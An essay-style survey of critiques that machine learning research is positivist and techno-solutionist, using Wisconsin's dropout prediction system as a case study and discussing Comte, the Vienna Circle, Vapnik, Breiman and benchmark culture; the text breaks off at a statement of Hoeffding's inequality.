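# Positivism and Techno-Solutionism in Machine Learning and Computing, and Their Critics

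## Epistemic cultures, and how machine learning research establishes a result

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Critics accuse machine learning research of positivism and, relatedly, techno-solutionism. Positivism is a family of views that take observation, measurement and formal method as the model of all knowledge. Techno-solutionism is a disposition to frame problems so that a technology is the answer before anyone has examined the problem.

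Many of these critics work in science and technology studies (STS), which studies how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and how science, technology and society shape each other. STS researchers often work as ethnographers, spending months or years among scientists or engineers to watch what they do and ask them about it. Moss (2021), in *The Objective Function*, did this for nearly two years at an applied machine learning laboratory in New York, two data science bootcamps and several conferences, and concluded that the work proceeds from a "naïve" empiricism with ties to positivist thought. Whether that is fair depends a good deal on how machine learning researchers establish a result.

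### Two laboratories

In STS, an epistemic culture is the set of practices, tools and standards that researchers in a field share and use to produce and justify knowledge. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) by comparing high energy physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, with molecular biologists in Heidelberg and Göttingen, whom she observed at work. Both groups called their work empirical and experimental, but they meant quite different things by those words.

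Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* describes two CERN experiments that were approved in 1978 and closed in 1991. The physicists could rarely observe the particles they studied directly, because most subatomic particles decay within a billionth of a second and leave only traces in a detector. Between 1987 and 1990 the experiments took data in only four periods of about four months each. The physicists spent far more time designing and testing the equipment and working out how it distorted the signal. They gave a raw measurement little weight until they had combined it with theory and computer simulation and attached a long list of possible errors. The list included disagreement among theories. For example, about 45 rival sets of functions described the density of quarks and gluons inside the proton, so the physicists preferred to run their analysis with all of them and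 report the spread of the answers as an uncertainty.

Molecular biologists handled their material every day. When a reaction failed, they usually changed the procedure and tried again without investigating why, and kept whatever worked. Knorr Cetina calls this strategy "blind variation". She did not rank it below the physicists' method, and the biologists had reasons for it. Physicists can correct for a known distortion by calculation, but when a faulty vector (a plasmid or virus that carries DNA) yields the wrong protein, biologists have to rebuild it. Knorr Cetina also argues that each habit depends on the others, so biologists would have to change many parts of their practice at once to work like physicists.

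Kruse and Silvast state the consequence in *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*: "A different machinery would have constructed different knowledge." This means that a field's tools and standards affect what it can find out about any one thing, which is a stronger claim than that fields study different things. Some results can still be better than others. The biologists, for example, could tell a failed reaction from a successful one.

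Machine learning has its own way of establishing results, and other fields are adopting it. *From inference to prediction*, a 2026 study of machine learning across the sciences, holds that techniques incorporate the criteria by which a discipline recognises legitimate knowledge. According to the study, disciplines that adopt machine learning techniques seem to be shifting from asking whether they can interpret a model to asking how well it predicts.

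### From a task to a published result

Several American states have built models that flag pupils likely to leave school early. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 and paused it in October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that met schools' current needs. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated nearly a decade of the system's data and models in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*.

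Researchers begin by choosing a task and stating it as a prediction. The task might be to predict, from state records on an eighth grader, whether the pupil will finish high school on time. The data don't determine this choice. At the New York laboratory, Moss heard a senior researcher tell colleagues that "your objective function is subjective". The objective function is the mathematical expression of the goal a model is trained to meet.

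Next they collect data. Wisconsin used more than 40 features of each pupil. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page lists the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, changes of school, and scores in English and mathematics, as well as the school attended and demographic attributes. Knorr Cetina (1999), in *What Is a Laboratory?*, points out that laboratories rarely work with objects as they occur in nature and instead use images, traces or extracts of them. A dataset similarly represents each pupil as a row of numbers.

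Each row also needs a label, the answer the model should learn to predict. Wisconsin's label was graduation within four years of entering high school. A pupil who took five years to graduate therefore got the same label as one who dropped out at sixteen.

The researchers then train the model on some of the records and keep the rest for testing. *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* (2025), a study of student dropout, used a typical split of 70% for training and 30% for testing. Wisconsin divided its pupils by year. It trained the eighth-grade model for 2020–21 on pupils who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, because their outcomes were already known.

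Training is a search for the function with the smallest average error on the training records. Wisconsin combined several standard methods, including random forests, which pool the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree is a chain of simple questions, such as whether a pupil missed more than 20 days of school.

After training comes the held-out test. The researchers run the model on the records they kept back and compare its predictions with the labels. Suppose there are *n* such pupils. For pupil *i*, write *xᵢ* for the features and *yᵢ* for the label; *f* is the model, and ℓ is a rule that assigns a penalty to each mistake. The test error is the average penalty:

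R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The researchers want to know the model's error on new pupils. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that they can infer it from the test error if the test records are independent of the model, are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes sufficient. The assumption of a fixed distribution is doubtful for school data, because schools change. When the pandemic closed Wisconsin's schools in March 2020, the state exams did not take place, and the department had to calculate the 2020–21 scores from exam results of 2018–19.

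Researchers need to choose the metric carefully when one outcome is rare. Around 90% of Wisconsin's pupils graduate on time, so a rule that predicts graduation for everybody is about 90% accurate but identifies nobody who needs help. Researchers often report the AUC instead, which is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen graduate above a randomly chosen non-graduate. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Wisconsin's eighth-grade predictions had an AUC of 0.80 over four cohorts totalling some 215,000 pupils. Earlier work on the system had estimated 0.86.

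A rule like "everybody graduates" is a baseline, a simple method that a new model has to beat. The significance of beating it depends on how strong the baseline is. The model in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer For Student Analytics* assigned students to thirteen types of trajectory and was right 94.9% of the time on held-out data, against 8.1% for always guessing the most common type. That is a very weak baseline, and the 94.9% measures agreement with types the researchers had defined themselves, not accuracy in predicting who drops out. Perdomo and colleagues tested Wisconsin's system against a stronger baseline, which predicted graduation only from facts about schools and districts, such as size, budget and average income. They found that adding facts about individual pupils improved the predictions only slightly.

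In much of machine learning, the baseline is the best previous result on a benchmark, a shared dataset and metric used to compare models. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the practice to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the American defence research agency, wanted a way to tell whether the artificial intelligence projects it paid for were making progress. They say that beating the best published score has since become the field's "iron rule", a term they take from Moritz Hardt. In Knorr Cetina's terms, this looks closer to molecular biology than to physics, because researchers can vary a model without fully knowing why one version works and select the version that scores best on the test set.

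Finally the paper goes to a conference, where other researchers review it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) names NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR as the central venues for deep learning, the family of many-layered models that now dominates the field. Some of the sharpest complaints about what passes review come from machine learning researchers. *Position* (2026) objects that the field judges work by benchmark numbers or by formal guarantees in idealised settings, although changing the random seed, the arbitrary number used to start a training run, can affect results more than the reported improvement does. It still calls benchmarks "indispensable infrastructure". *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) relays Koch and Peterson's argument that if only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, the safest career choice is to improve a proven method a little. Other kinds of paper do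 get published, such as the Wisconsin evaluation, which asks whether individual risk scores are needed at all. Perdomo and colleagues published it in 2025 at a computing conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

### What the test settles and what it leaves open

Comparing predictions with outcomes is a good way to establish how often a warning flag is right. Wisconsin flagged a pupil as high risk if the estimated chance of on-time graduation fell below about 75%, and roughly 11% of pupils got that flag each year. Perdomo and colleagues found that nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, 83% of those at moderate risk, and just under 70% of those at high risk. The flagged pupils were therefore much less likely to graduate on time than the low-risk group. But most of them still did, so a teacher who read the flag as a forecast of failure would have been wrong more often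 than right (some of them may have graduated because the flag brought them help). The scores also ranked pupils soundly but understated their chances. The department explained that a pupil with a score of 60 resembled earlier pupils of whom 60% had graduated on time, but pupils with a given score graduated at a higher rate than the score implied. Critics of the field have little reason to dispute these findings.

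The measured score of a set of models supports a substantial inference only together with added assumptions, and somebody has to defend those assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka write this as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurement, A the assumptions and I the inference.

The test does not show why pupils leave. Absence predicts dropout, but a pupil may miss school because of illness, a job or bullying, and the attendance record looks the same in each case. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) reports a standing criticism of dropout prediction, that the features most important to a model are not necessarily the ones where an intervention would work. To find out what absence means in a particular pupil's life, someone has to talk to the pupil, as interpretive researchers do. Statistics can help answer other parts of the question. In Wisconsin, just five schools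 accounted for 10% of all dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues take such patterns as support for what education researchers had already concluded from qualitative work, that the causes lie largely in unequal schools and neighbourhoods.

The test also cannot show whether the label captures what matters. Wisconsin used its scores to judge which pupils needed help, but the label, on-time graduation, is at best a partial measure of that need. A pupil may graduate on schedule having learned little, or take a fifth year for good reasons. A model could therefore predict the label perfectly and still not identify which pupils need help.

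The department called its score a "starting point for inquiry" and left schools to decide how to respond to a flag. To see whether the label helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the line between moderate and high risk. These pupils are nearly alike except for the label, so a gap in their graduation rates estimates its effect. The high-risk label appeared to raise the chance of on-time graduation by about 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. This may be partly because schools do not always act on a flag. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, surveyed users of a similar system and found that in 39% of the schools, staff used no data in any interventions they made with pupils. Fewer than a quarter of the people contacted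 replied, so the figure is rough.

A flag can also have unplanned effects. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a Black pupil from Wisconsin objected that the words "high risk" do nothing to motivate the pupils they describe. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) goes further and argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, so improving a model's test accuracy would not answer the objection.

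Researchers who build and study such models know about this gap. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), a group that includes computer scientists, statisticians and legal scholars, argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that researchers should treat deploying a prediction system as a change of policy and measure the decisions and outcomes that follow. How fundamental the problem is remains in dispute. Critics make three claims that call for different evidence: that the culture of machine learning research is positivist and solutionist, that this culture does harm by producing worse knowledge or worse technology, and that pluralism, the acceptance of several methods and standards of knowledge within one field, would do better.

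## What "positivism" means and how well it describes machine learning

It is hard to judge whether machine learning research is positivist, because the word has had at least three meanings. The French philosopher Auguste Comte coined it in the nineteenth century for a programme to turn the study of society into a science. In the 1920s and 1930s the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists, defended logical positivism, a theory about which statements have factual meaning. In textbooks on social research, positivism is the set of assumptions that there is one reality, that a detached observer can know it, that measurement is the way to know it, and that the findings are neutral.

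Critics who call machine learning positivist usually use the word in its textbook sense. The main evidence against that description is that machine learning researchers have mostly cared whether a model predicts well, and much less whether it is true. This is hardly evidence against calling the field positivist in Comte's sense, since Comte also told scientists not to look for causes.

### Comte's science of society

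Comte published the first volume of his *Course of Positive Philosophy* in 1830. According to *A neo-positivist theory of scientific change* (Bycroft, 2024), his system followed from the single principle that science should describe phenomena rather than discover their causes. Comte ranked the sciences by the complexity of what they describe, and thought they had become scientific in the same order: astronomy, physics, chemistry, biology and finally sociology, which he also called social physics. He also had a political aim, which was for sociology to complete a revolution that he believed had begun in the Middle Ages and come to a head in France in 1789.

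Some people who work with large datasets openly trace their approach to Comte. Alex Pentland, a computer scientist at MIT, revived the name "social physics" for his attempt to derive laws of social behaviour from digital records of how people interact. Moss quotes Pentland's view that Comte's theories were often too simple but that Comte "was going in the right direction".

Most machine learning is more modest. Wisconsin's dropout model contains no law of adolescence, and the state did not build it to reorganise society. Machine learning also differs from Comte's science in its methods. Comte insisted that each science needs methods suited to its subject, so astronomers observe but do not experiment, and sociologists use history but not mathematics. Random forests, one of the methods Wisconsin used, work the same way on data about pupils, tumours and handwritten digits. Like Comte, though,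 machine learning practitioners are willing to describe regularities without explaining them, and they value prediction highly.

### The Vienna Circle

The Vienna Circle met from the mid-1920s around the philosopher Moritz Schlick. Its members held, roughly, that a statement is about the world only if some possible observation would count for or against it. They considered logic and mathematics true by the rules of language alone. They dismissed much of traditional metaphysics as empty because it fit neither category.

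They treated the dispute over whether reality exists independently of the mind in the same way. In *Pseudoproblems in Philosophy* (1928), Rudolf Carnap imagined two geographers, a realist and an idealist, who go to Africa to find out whether a legendary mountain exists. The two will agree about whether it is there, how high it is and what shape it has. Carnap concluded that any remaining disagreement between them is not factual. A logical positivist of this kind is therefore neither a realist in the textbook sense nor an anti-realist.

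Carnap was also more tolerant of rival frameworks than the word "positivist" now suggests. In *The Logical Syntax of Language* (1934) he argued that there is no single correct logic, and that people may build whatever formal language they like provided they state its rules. He later extended this idea to questions about what exists. For example, he thought that whether to adopt a language that refers to numbers was a practical choice, to be judged by how useful the language is. But his tolerance was limited to frameworks with explicit rules, which interpretive research rarely has.

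The Circle was not politically neutral either. Otto Neurath, an economist and sociologist, ran a planning office in Munich during the Bavarian revolution of 1919, and a court convicted him for it. Back in Vienna, he founded a museum that used pictures to explain social statistics to working people. He argued that planners cannot convert housing, health and leisure into one common unit, and that they have to compare whole plans and choose between them. This view is hard to reconcile with training a model on a single objective function. Carnap recalled decades later that most members were socialists but liked to keep their philosophy separate from their politics, and that Neurath criticised them for it.

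Few machine learning researchers hold any theory of meaning, so calling them logical positivists would be a mistake. The Vienna Circle matters here mainly because critics sometimes use its name for views it rejected.

### The textbook sense

The fullest application of the textbook sense to technologists comes from Malik and Malik (2021), in *Critical Technical Awakenings*, an article in a special issue on technology ethics. Maya Malik is a social work researcher and Momin Malik a data scientist. They adapt a chart by Egon Guba and Yvonna Lincoln that sorts social research into paradigms, which are sets of basic assumptions about what exists and how people can know it. This is a shortened version:

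| Paradigm | What exists | How people can know it | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivism | One reality, independent of what people think of it | Reason and observation give neutral findings that hold everywhere | Experiments and tests of hypotheses |
| Postpositivism | One reality, which people grasp only imperfectly | Findings are provisional, and social factors can distort them | Attempts to refute hypotheses, mostly with numbers |
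| Critical theory | A reality that power and history have shaped and hidden | Who finds something out affects what it means | Dialogue and debate |
| Constructivism | Several "truths", each with a history | Nobody has a neutral standpoint | Interpretation of sources, including their hidden assumptions |
| Participatory research | Realities that people make together | People learn by involving others in the inquiry | Joint inquiry and action |

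Constructivism, in this scheme, is the view that knowledge is a product of history, culture and material conditions, and would have been different had those been different. Such knowledge can still be solid. Malik and Malik compare it to a house, which is real even though somebody built it at a certain time out of certain materials. Similarly, another state could define "dropout" with a cutoff other than Wisconsin's four years, but a young person without a diploma faces real difficulties under either definition.

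The table has no row for interpretivism, the view that to understand what people do, researchers must find out what their actions mean to them. Its method is the interpretation listed under constructivism. The two views often go together, but one does not require the other. An interpretivist might ask a pupil why she stays at home on Mondays, while a constructivist might ask how officials came to treat absence as a sign of risk. Someone can believe that the question about Mondays has a single true answer and still think that only a conversation will reveal it.

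Malik and Malik classify the purest form of the "technical perspective" as positivist. They add that people in technical fields are often positivists without realising that other positions exist, but warn that the categories overlap and that one person may mix assumptions from more than one. The statement they quote as a pure expression of positivism comes from outside machine learning. In it, the physicists Jean Bricmont and Alan Sokal write that scientists of course want to discover "how the world really is". Malik and Malik describe today's machine learning as "instrumentally focused on achieving specific tasks", which is a different attitude from wanting to discover how the world is.

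### Prediction instead of truth

Realists want a model to describe the mechanism that produces the data, while instrumentalists judge it only by how well it predicts. In *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, a history of what he calls "data positivism", Jones (2018) argues that machine learning grew more out of an engineering culture that cared about useful predictions than out of a scientific culture that cared about truth.

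Much of the early work took place in laboratories funded by the American military and intelligence agencies. In the early 1960s, engineers at Philco, a division of Ford, worked under an Army contract on recognising features in photographs automatically. Researchers in this field, pattern recognition, also wrote programs to read the numbers printed on cheques. Some used early neural networks, which had begun as models of the brain. By the late 1960s, Jones writes, most no longer cared much whether the networks resembled human thought, as long as they classified correctly. Statisticians elsewhere rebelled against mathematical theory at about the same time. Hayashi Chikio, who developed a "science of data" in Japan, called mathematical statistics "good-for-nothing and not understandable".

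The clearest statement of the philosophy came from Vladimir Vapnik, who worked on pattern recognition at a Soviet control institute in the 1960s and 1970s and later moved to Bell Labs in the United States. Looking back in 2006, he contrasted two ways of learning from data. In the generative approach, which he called realist, a researcher first tries to understand how the data arise and bases predictions on that understanding. In the predictive approach, which he called instrumentalist, the researcher just looks for the function that best fits the data. Vapnik credited the predictive approach with much of the success of pattern recognition.

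Vapnik, in *Problems of Empirical Inference Science*, a set of lecture slides, puts the difference in mathematical form. Write *α* for the parameters of a model, *α̂* for the values a researcher estimates from data and *α₀* for the ideal values. *R(α)* is the average penalty the model would incur on new cases, and ε is a small number. Classical statistics aims to identify the unknown function:

‖α̂ − α₀‖ ≤ ε

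Vapnik's theory aims only to imitate it:

R(α̂) − R(α₀) ≤ ε

The first condition requires the estimated parameters to be close to the right ones. The second requires only that the model predict nearly as well as the best one available. Suppose that every pupil in a state misses exactly as many days in spring as in autumn, and that the true risk score is twice the number of autumn absences. A model that doubles the spring absences will still give every pupil the correct score. It imitates the true score perfectly, so it meets the second condition, but it fails the first because it has identified the wrong variable. Nobody would notice the error until a school reduced absences in one term but not the other.

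Vapnik had a practical reason for settling for imitation. If approximating a function of one variable takes *N* terms, a comparably smooth function of *d* variables takes *Nᵈ*. With Wisconsin's 40-odd features at ten terms each, that means estimating at least 10⁴⁰ numbers, far more than any school system has the data to estimate. Vapnik's theory avoids the problem by limiting the flexibility of the set of candidate functions, by a measure that need not depend on the number of variables.

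Cherkassky, in *Vladimir Cherkassky Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, goes further and argues that instrumentalism follows from the theory itself, because finite data are enough to estimate a good predictive model but not a true one. This seems too strong. A statistician who assumes a particular form for the model can estimate its parameters from finite data and give a margin of error, though the data cannot prove that the assumed form is right. Predictive guarantees also require an assumption, that old and new cases come from the same fixed distribution. Vapnik's theory treats that distribution as unknown, which means that it exists whether or not anyone describes it. Researchers who take this approach are instrumentalists about their models, but they still assume that a single real process generates the data.

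### Breiman's two cultures

Leo Breiman, an American statistician, brought the dispute to a wide audience in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). After leaving a university post and consulting for thirteen years, he returned to find that nearly every article in the leading theoretical journal began by assuming that a given model had generated the data. He guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to this "data modelling culture". The other 2%, along with many people in other fields, belonged to the "algorithmic modelling culture", whose members treat the mechanism as unknown and look for any function that predicts well. Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, remembers that the division bothered Breiman "a lot".

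The school example shows the difference (the numbers are invented). A data modeller might assume that a pupil's chance *p* of graduating on time depends on the number of days missed, *d*, in this way:

log(p / (1 − p)) = 3 − 0.1d

The chance is then about 88% for a pupil who misses 10 days and 50% for one who misses 30. The equation also implies that each further day of absence lowers the odds of graduating by about 10%, whether it is the third day or the fortieth. The modeller can report the 0.1 as a finding, with a confidence interval.

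An algorithmic modeller might grow a decision tree, which sorts pupils through a series of yes-or-no questions. One tree might predict that pupils will graduate unless they missed more than 20 days and also changed school that year. A random forest, which Breiman developed, grows hundreds of such trees, each on a random sample of the records and with a random choice of features, and combines their predictions by majority vote. The researcher assumes nothing about how absence affects graduation and judges the forest by its errors on new pupils. The forest doesn't give a single number, such as 0.1, for the effect of absence.

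Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model's mechanism, not nature's. If the model imitates nature poorly, even a precise coefficient provides little information about nature. In one example, he used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, the kind of model in the equation above, reduced the error rate to 17.4%, and a random forest reduced it to 12.3%.

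Breiman then looked at which variables appeared most important in each method. In the regression, these were variables 7 and 11, but a regression with only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everybody. For the forest, he shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the errors increased. Variables 12 and 17 stood out, and a forest using either of them alone had an error rate of only 14.3%. He concluded that better predictions go with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

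Breiman was not a strict instrumentalist, because he used prediction as evidence about nature. He listed two goals for statistics, to predict and to learn how nature connects inputs with outputs. His own results show why treating prediction as evidence is risky. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and he noted that many of the resulting equations usually predict almost equally well but differ on which variables matter. He named this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. When he trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting points, he got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. Researchers can therefore use test error to reject models that predict badly, but not to decide which of several similarly accurate models describes nature correctly.

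The first item in the textbook definition, one knowable reality, fits machine learning only partly. Vapnik gave up on describing the underlying mechanism, while Breiman hoped to learn about it indirectly. Neither treated a fitted model as a description of reality, so the charge of naïve realism is weak against both. But their attitude is close to Comte's rule that science should describe phenomena without looking for hidden causes, and Jones sees no contradiction in calling instrumentalists positivists. By positivism he means the hope of moving beyond older, theory-laden categories by characterising individual people directly from data. He adds that the resulting systems have often strengthened traditional categories of race, sex and class.

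### The detached observer

What researchers write about their methods may differ from what they do at work, and the best evidence of what they do comes from ethnography. Moss did his fieldwork between 2017 and 2019, including twelve months as a technical writing intern at the small Brooklyn laboratory he calls Over the Horizon. The laboratory published reports on new machine learning techniques, built prototypes to demonstrate them and advised companies. Moss wrote for its newsletter, drafted chapters of its reports and took notes at meetings with clients. He also interviewed practitioners in San Francisco and followed the online forums where they discuss their work.

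The "naïve" empiricism Moss found is "the belief that the data speak for themselves", a phrase from debates in archaeology. He describes two researchers after a sales call with a manufacturer of turbine parts, excited about predicting from sensor records which parts of an aircraft engine will fail soon. As far as Moss knew, neither had ever worked in aerospace, yet they were confident that the method would work there. It is less clear whether this confidence was naïve, since the predictions could have been checked against what happened to the engines.

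Moss compares two popular accounts of working with data. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, wrote that with enough data "the numbers speak for themselves" and that theories of human behaviour had become unnecessary. DJ Patil, who helped to define the job of data scientist, described people who turn a problem into clear hypotheses and test them. The accounts contradict each other, yet Moss heard versions of both from practitioners. He argues that the field draws authority from each. Talk of hypotheses borrows the prestige of the scientific method, and the idea that data need no interpretation hides the researcher's role.

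At a 2011 industry conference, John Rauser called the eighteenth-century astronomer Tobias Mayer the first data scientist because Mayer had used 27 observations to calculate the Moon's wobble when three would have been enough. Moss reads the story as a celebration of naïve empiricism. But it is weak support for using data without theory, because Mayer needed the geometry of a rotating Moon to turn his observations into equations.

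Researchers also describe using a good deal of judgement in successful projects. In the 1970s Breiman worked on detecting chlorine in chemical compounds from their mass spectra, which record the weights of a compound's fragments. He had data on 30,000 compounds, and his decision tree was about 95% accurate. Its questions came from a set of 1,500 yes–no questions that the team wrote after studying the marks that chlorine leaves in a spectrum. The statistician John Tukey, whom Moss presents as a forerunner of naïve empiricism, wrote in 1962 that data analysis depends on judgement and that theory should "guide, not command". The senior researcher in Brooklyn who told colleagues that their objective function was subjective clearly did not see himself as a detached observer.

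The image of the detached observer therefore fits how researchers present machine learning results better than it fits what they believe. Moss found that they learn to point to the mechanism that produced an analysis and to play down their own part in it. His evidence comes mainly from one small commercial laboratory, along with training courses and conferences, so university researchers may talk differently. He also collected it before large language models became common.

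### Measurement and neutrality

Quantification is the part of the textbook definition of positivism that best fits machine learning. Models train on numbers, so a researcher who wants to use a pupil's account of her own life has to convert it into numbers first. But quantification is not unique to positivism. Postpositivists also prioritize quantitative methods, and constructivists can count things, provided they ask where the categories came from.

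According to the positivist row of the table, researchers should also state a hypothesis, work out what it implies and test the implication. Machine learning researchers often skip the first step and let an algorithm find the function. They then use held-out data to test the function's accuracy, not a hypothesis about why it works. Tukey had similarly thought that data analysis should serve discovery as much as confirmation, and that analysts should accept being wrong moderately often in order to find more.

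Neutrality includes the value-free ideal, the view that moral and political values should play no part in judging whether evidence supports a claim. It also includes a ranking of people. According to Malik and Malik, positivists think that those who can carry out scientific tests have privileged access to the truth, and regard other kinds of knowledge as inferior. Malik and Malik also describe an attitude that treats formal methods as morally better as well as more useful, so that persuading people with a story seems slightly dishonest even when it works.

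The evidence that machine learning researchers share this attitude is patchy. Anderson, whose dismissal of social theory is often quoted, was a magazine editor. Philip Agre, who trained in artificial intelligence at MIT in the 1980s, heard colleagues call the social sciences sterile, but they belonged to an earlier generation that used other methods. Three Google researchers took a milder view in a well-known 2009 article that Jones discusses. They said that sciences dealing with people had resisted elegant mathematics, and that large amounts of data could help where elegant theory had failed. They were arguing against simple equations and did not discuss interviews.

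Some researchers fit the postpositivist row better. The team that evaluated Wisconsin's system treated its estimates as uncertain, checked whether the scores helped, and read its results alongside earlier qualitative work on why pupils leave school. The team still put numbers first and used the qualitative work for context, which matches Malik and Malik's description of postpositivism.

### Is it only a term of abuse?

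Hardly anyone in machine learning calls themselves a positivist, and most people who use the word mean it as a criticism. Bycroft observes that historians of science disagree about what a general history of science should look like, but nearly all agree that it must not be positivist. Because the word has this reputation, people can call a view positivist instead of arguing against it.

Blau (2025), in *Social Science and Its Critics*, argues that many critics of social science attack a positivism that few social scientists now practise, one that looks for laws, makes predictions and avoids values. He checked an issue of the *American Political Science Review*, a journal with a reputation for positivism. Of its fourteen full-length empirical or methodological articles, none looked for laws or made predictions, three were qualitative and seven explicitly addressed questions about values. One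 issue is a small sample, but part of Blau's point is that critics should address the better work even if it is rare. He also concedes that much social science is poor and suggests that the arrogance of some social scientists has encouraged the caricature.

The same defence works less well for machine learning, because its researchers do make predictions, and many treat prediction as the goal. Blau distinguishes forecasting from testing the implications of an explanation. He borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster about why standing ovations have become more common on Broadway. If audiences stand because they want to feel that an expensive ticket was worth the money, ovations should be less common at cheap shows, and researchers can check whether they are. Social scientists use predictions of this sort to choose between explanations, but a good forecast of dropout does not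 serve that purpose.

Positivism also has defenders. Malik and Malik, who reject it, report one of the political arguments for it, which is that people who attack science for reactionary ends, such as climate change deniers and religious nationalists, have borrowed the language of plural truths to protect their own claims from criticism. On this view, weaker parties can appeal to a single reality that anyone can investigate. The argument supports realism more than it supports positivism as a whole, because a critical theorist can also believe that a powerful group is hiding the truth.

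Bycroft defends a revised form of positivism. He drops Comte's fixed ranking of the sciences and narrow idea of scientific method, but keeps the thesis that methods change when people apply them to new material. Classification, for example, changed when naturalists extended it from plants to minerals. In the eighteenth century Carl Linnaeus classified plants by counting visible parts such as stamens. Naturalists who tried to classify minerals in the same spirit found that looking was not enough. René-Just Haüy, whom a rival accused of "mutilating" crystals, split them along their natural planes until the shape stopped changing, and used the core that remained to identify the species.

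Bycroft says none of this requires realism. A follower of the philosopher George Berkeley, who thought that only minds and ideas exist, could accept all of it by treating crystals as patterns of ideas in the mind of God. Bycroft also wants to use the history of science to defend the humanities as a rational enterprise. A positivist of his kind need not look down on historians or think that numbers are the only evidence.

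Bycroft does not discuss machine learning, but his thesis suggests a criticism of it that a positivist could make. Researchers developed the standard methods on material such as printed digits and photographs of tanks, which do not change when a machine reads them. A pupil may well change when a teacher sees the words "high risk", and the evaluators in Wisconsin needed a different kind of analysis to find out whether that happened. Comte's principle that methods should suit their subject would have led them to expect this.

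### Which parts of the label fit

The label "positivist" fits machine learning best when it refers to measurement, describing regularities without explaining them, and presenting results as if nobody in particular had produced them. Naïve realism, the search for laws, and the testing of stated hypotheses fit the field's theory poorly. Only some groups of researchers look down on other kinds of knowledge. Most of the features that fit come from Comte, and "instrumentalist" usually describes how researchers judge their models more accurately than "positivist" does.

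Even when researchers are instrumentalists about a model, other people may take its output as fact. Moss gives the example of sentiment analysis, in which a program classifies a message about a product as positive or negative. This method treats sentiment as a property of the text, measured on a fixed scale, that does not depend on who wrote the message to whom. The researcher who trained the program may claim only that its output usually matches human labels, but a client who sees most messages classified as negative will probably conclude that customers are unhappy. Similarly, a Wisconsin score was the share of similar past pupils who had graduated, but it was presented to teachers as a description of an individual pupil.

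## Prediction on unseen data as the test of knowledge

Machine learning researchers can defend their reliance on prediction without taking a side in philosophy, because other people can check predictions. If researchers share their data and code, anyone who doubts a published score can rerun the model to check it. An unknown student can therefore show that their model outperforms a famous laboratory's without anyone having to trust the student's judgement.

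Fields that study people often cannot offer this. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large replication analysis in which 38% of the code was unusable and only 31% of the workflows were reproduced.

### Shared tasks

The statistician David Donoho makes the fullest case for the practice in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He attributes the speed of recent progress in AI to what he calls frictionless reproducibility, in which researchers share their data, share code that others can rerun exactly, and compete in challenges. A challenge has a public dataset, a task with a numerical score, competitors and a public leaderboard.

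Donoho thinks shared data, shared code and a competitive challenge are all necessary. In the million-dollar Netflix contest, competitors had the same data and the same score but mostly did not share their code, so they could not build on each other's work. Some medical researchers share their code but have to keep patient records private, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis. If researchers share data and code without a challenge, others can check the work but have no particular reason to. With all three, a researcher can rerun a rival's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, change something and post a better score, and the rivals then do the same.

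The practice predates its name. Donoho credits the computer scientists Benjamin Recht and Moritz Hardt with pointing out that Bill Highleyman was already sharing data in the late 1950s with people who were in effect competing on it. *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024) lists the sixteen discussions that a journal published alongside Donoho's article, including one by Recht and one by Lorena Barba, who called the path to frictionless reproducibility "still under construction".

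It is harder to show that these habits caused the progress. Donoho himself estimates that the world's computing capacity has grown perhaps 10,000-fold since smartphones appeared, and companies have spent billions on deep learning. Either could explain much of the improvement. His best evidence against this is that challenges brought face, fingerprint and voice recognition from poor performance to human level over several decades, through a series of different techniques, before deep learning emerged.

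Challenges can also reward something other than prediction. Donoho describes one, with more than 100 competitors, in which the organisers invented several statistical models, generated artificial data from them and asked entrants to work out which subgroups the data contained. The organisers could score the answers because they had built the models. Such a contest rewards what Vapnik called identification, which is harder than imitation. But organisers don't know the true processes behind real data, such as those that lead pupils to leave school, so contests on real data usually ask competitors to predict a recorded outcome.

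### What a held-out test guarantees

The held-out test also has a mathematical justification. Suppose researchers fix a model *f* before anyone looks at the test data, and then run it on *n* cases drawn independently from the population they care about. Write *R(f)* for the model's true error rate in that population and *R̂(f)* for the rate they measure. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, limits the chance that the two differ by more than some margin ε:

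P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

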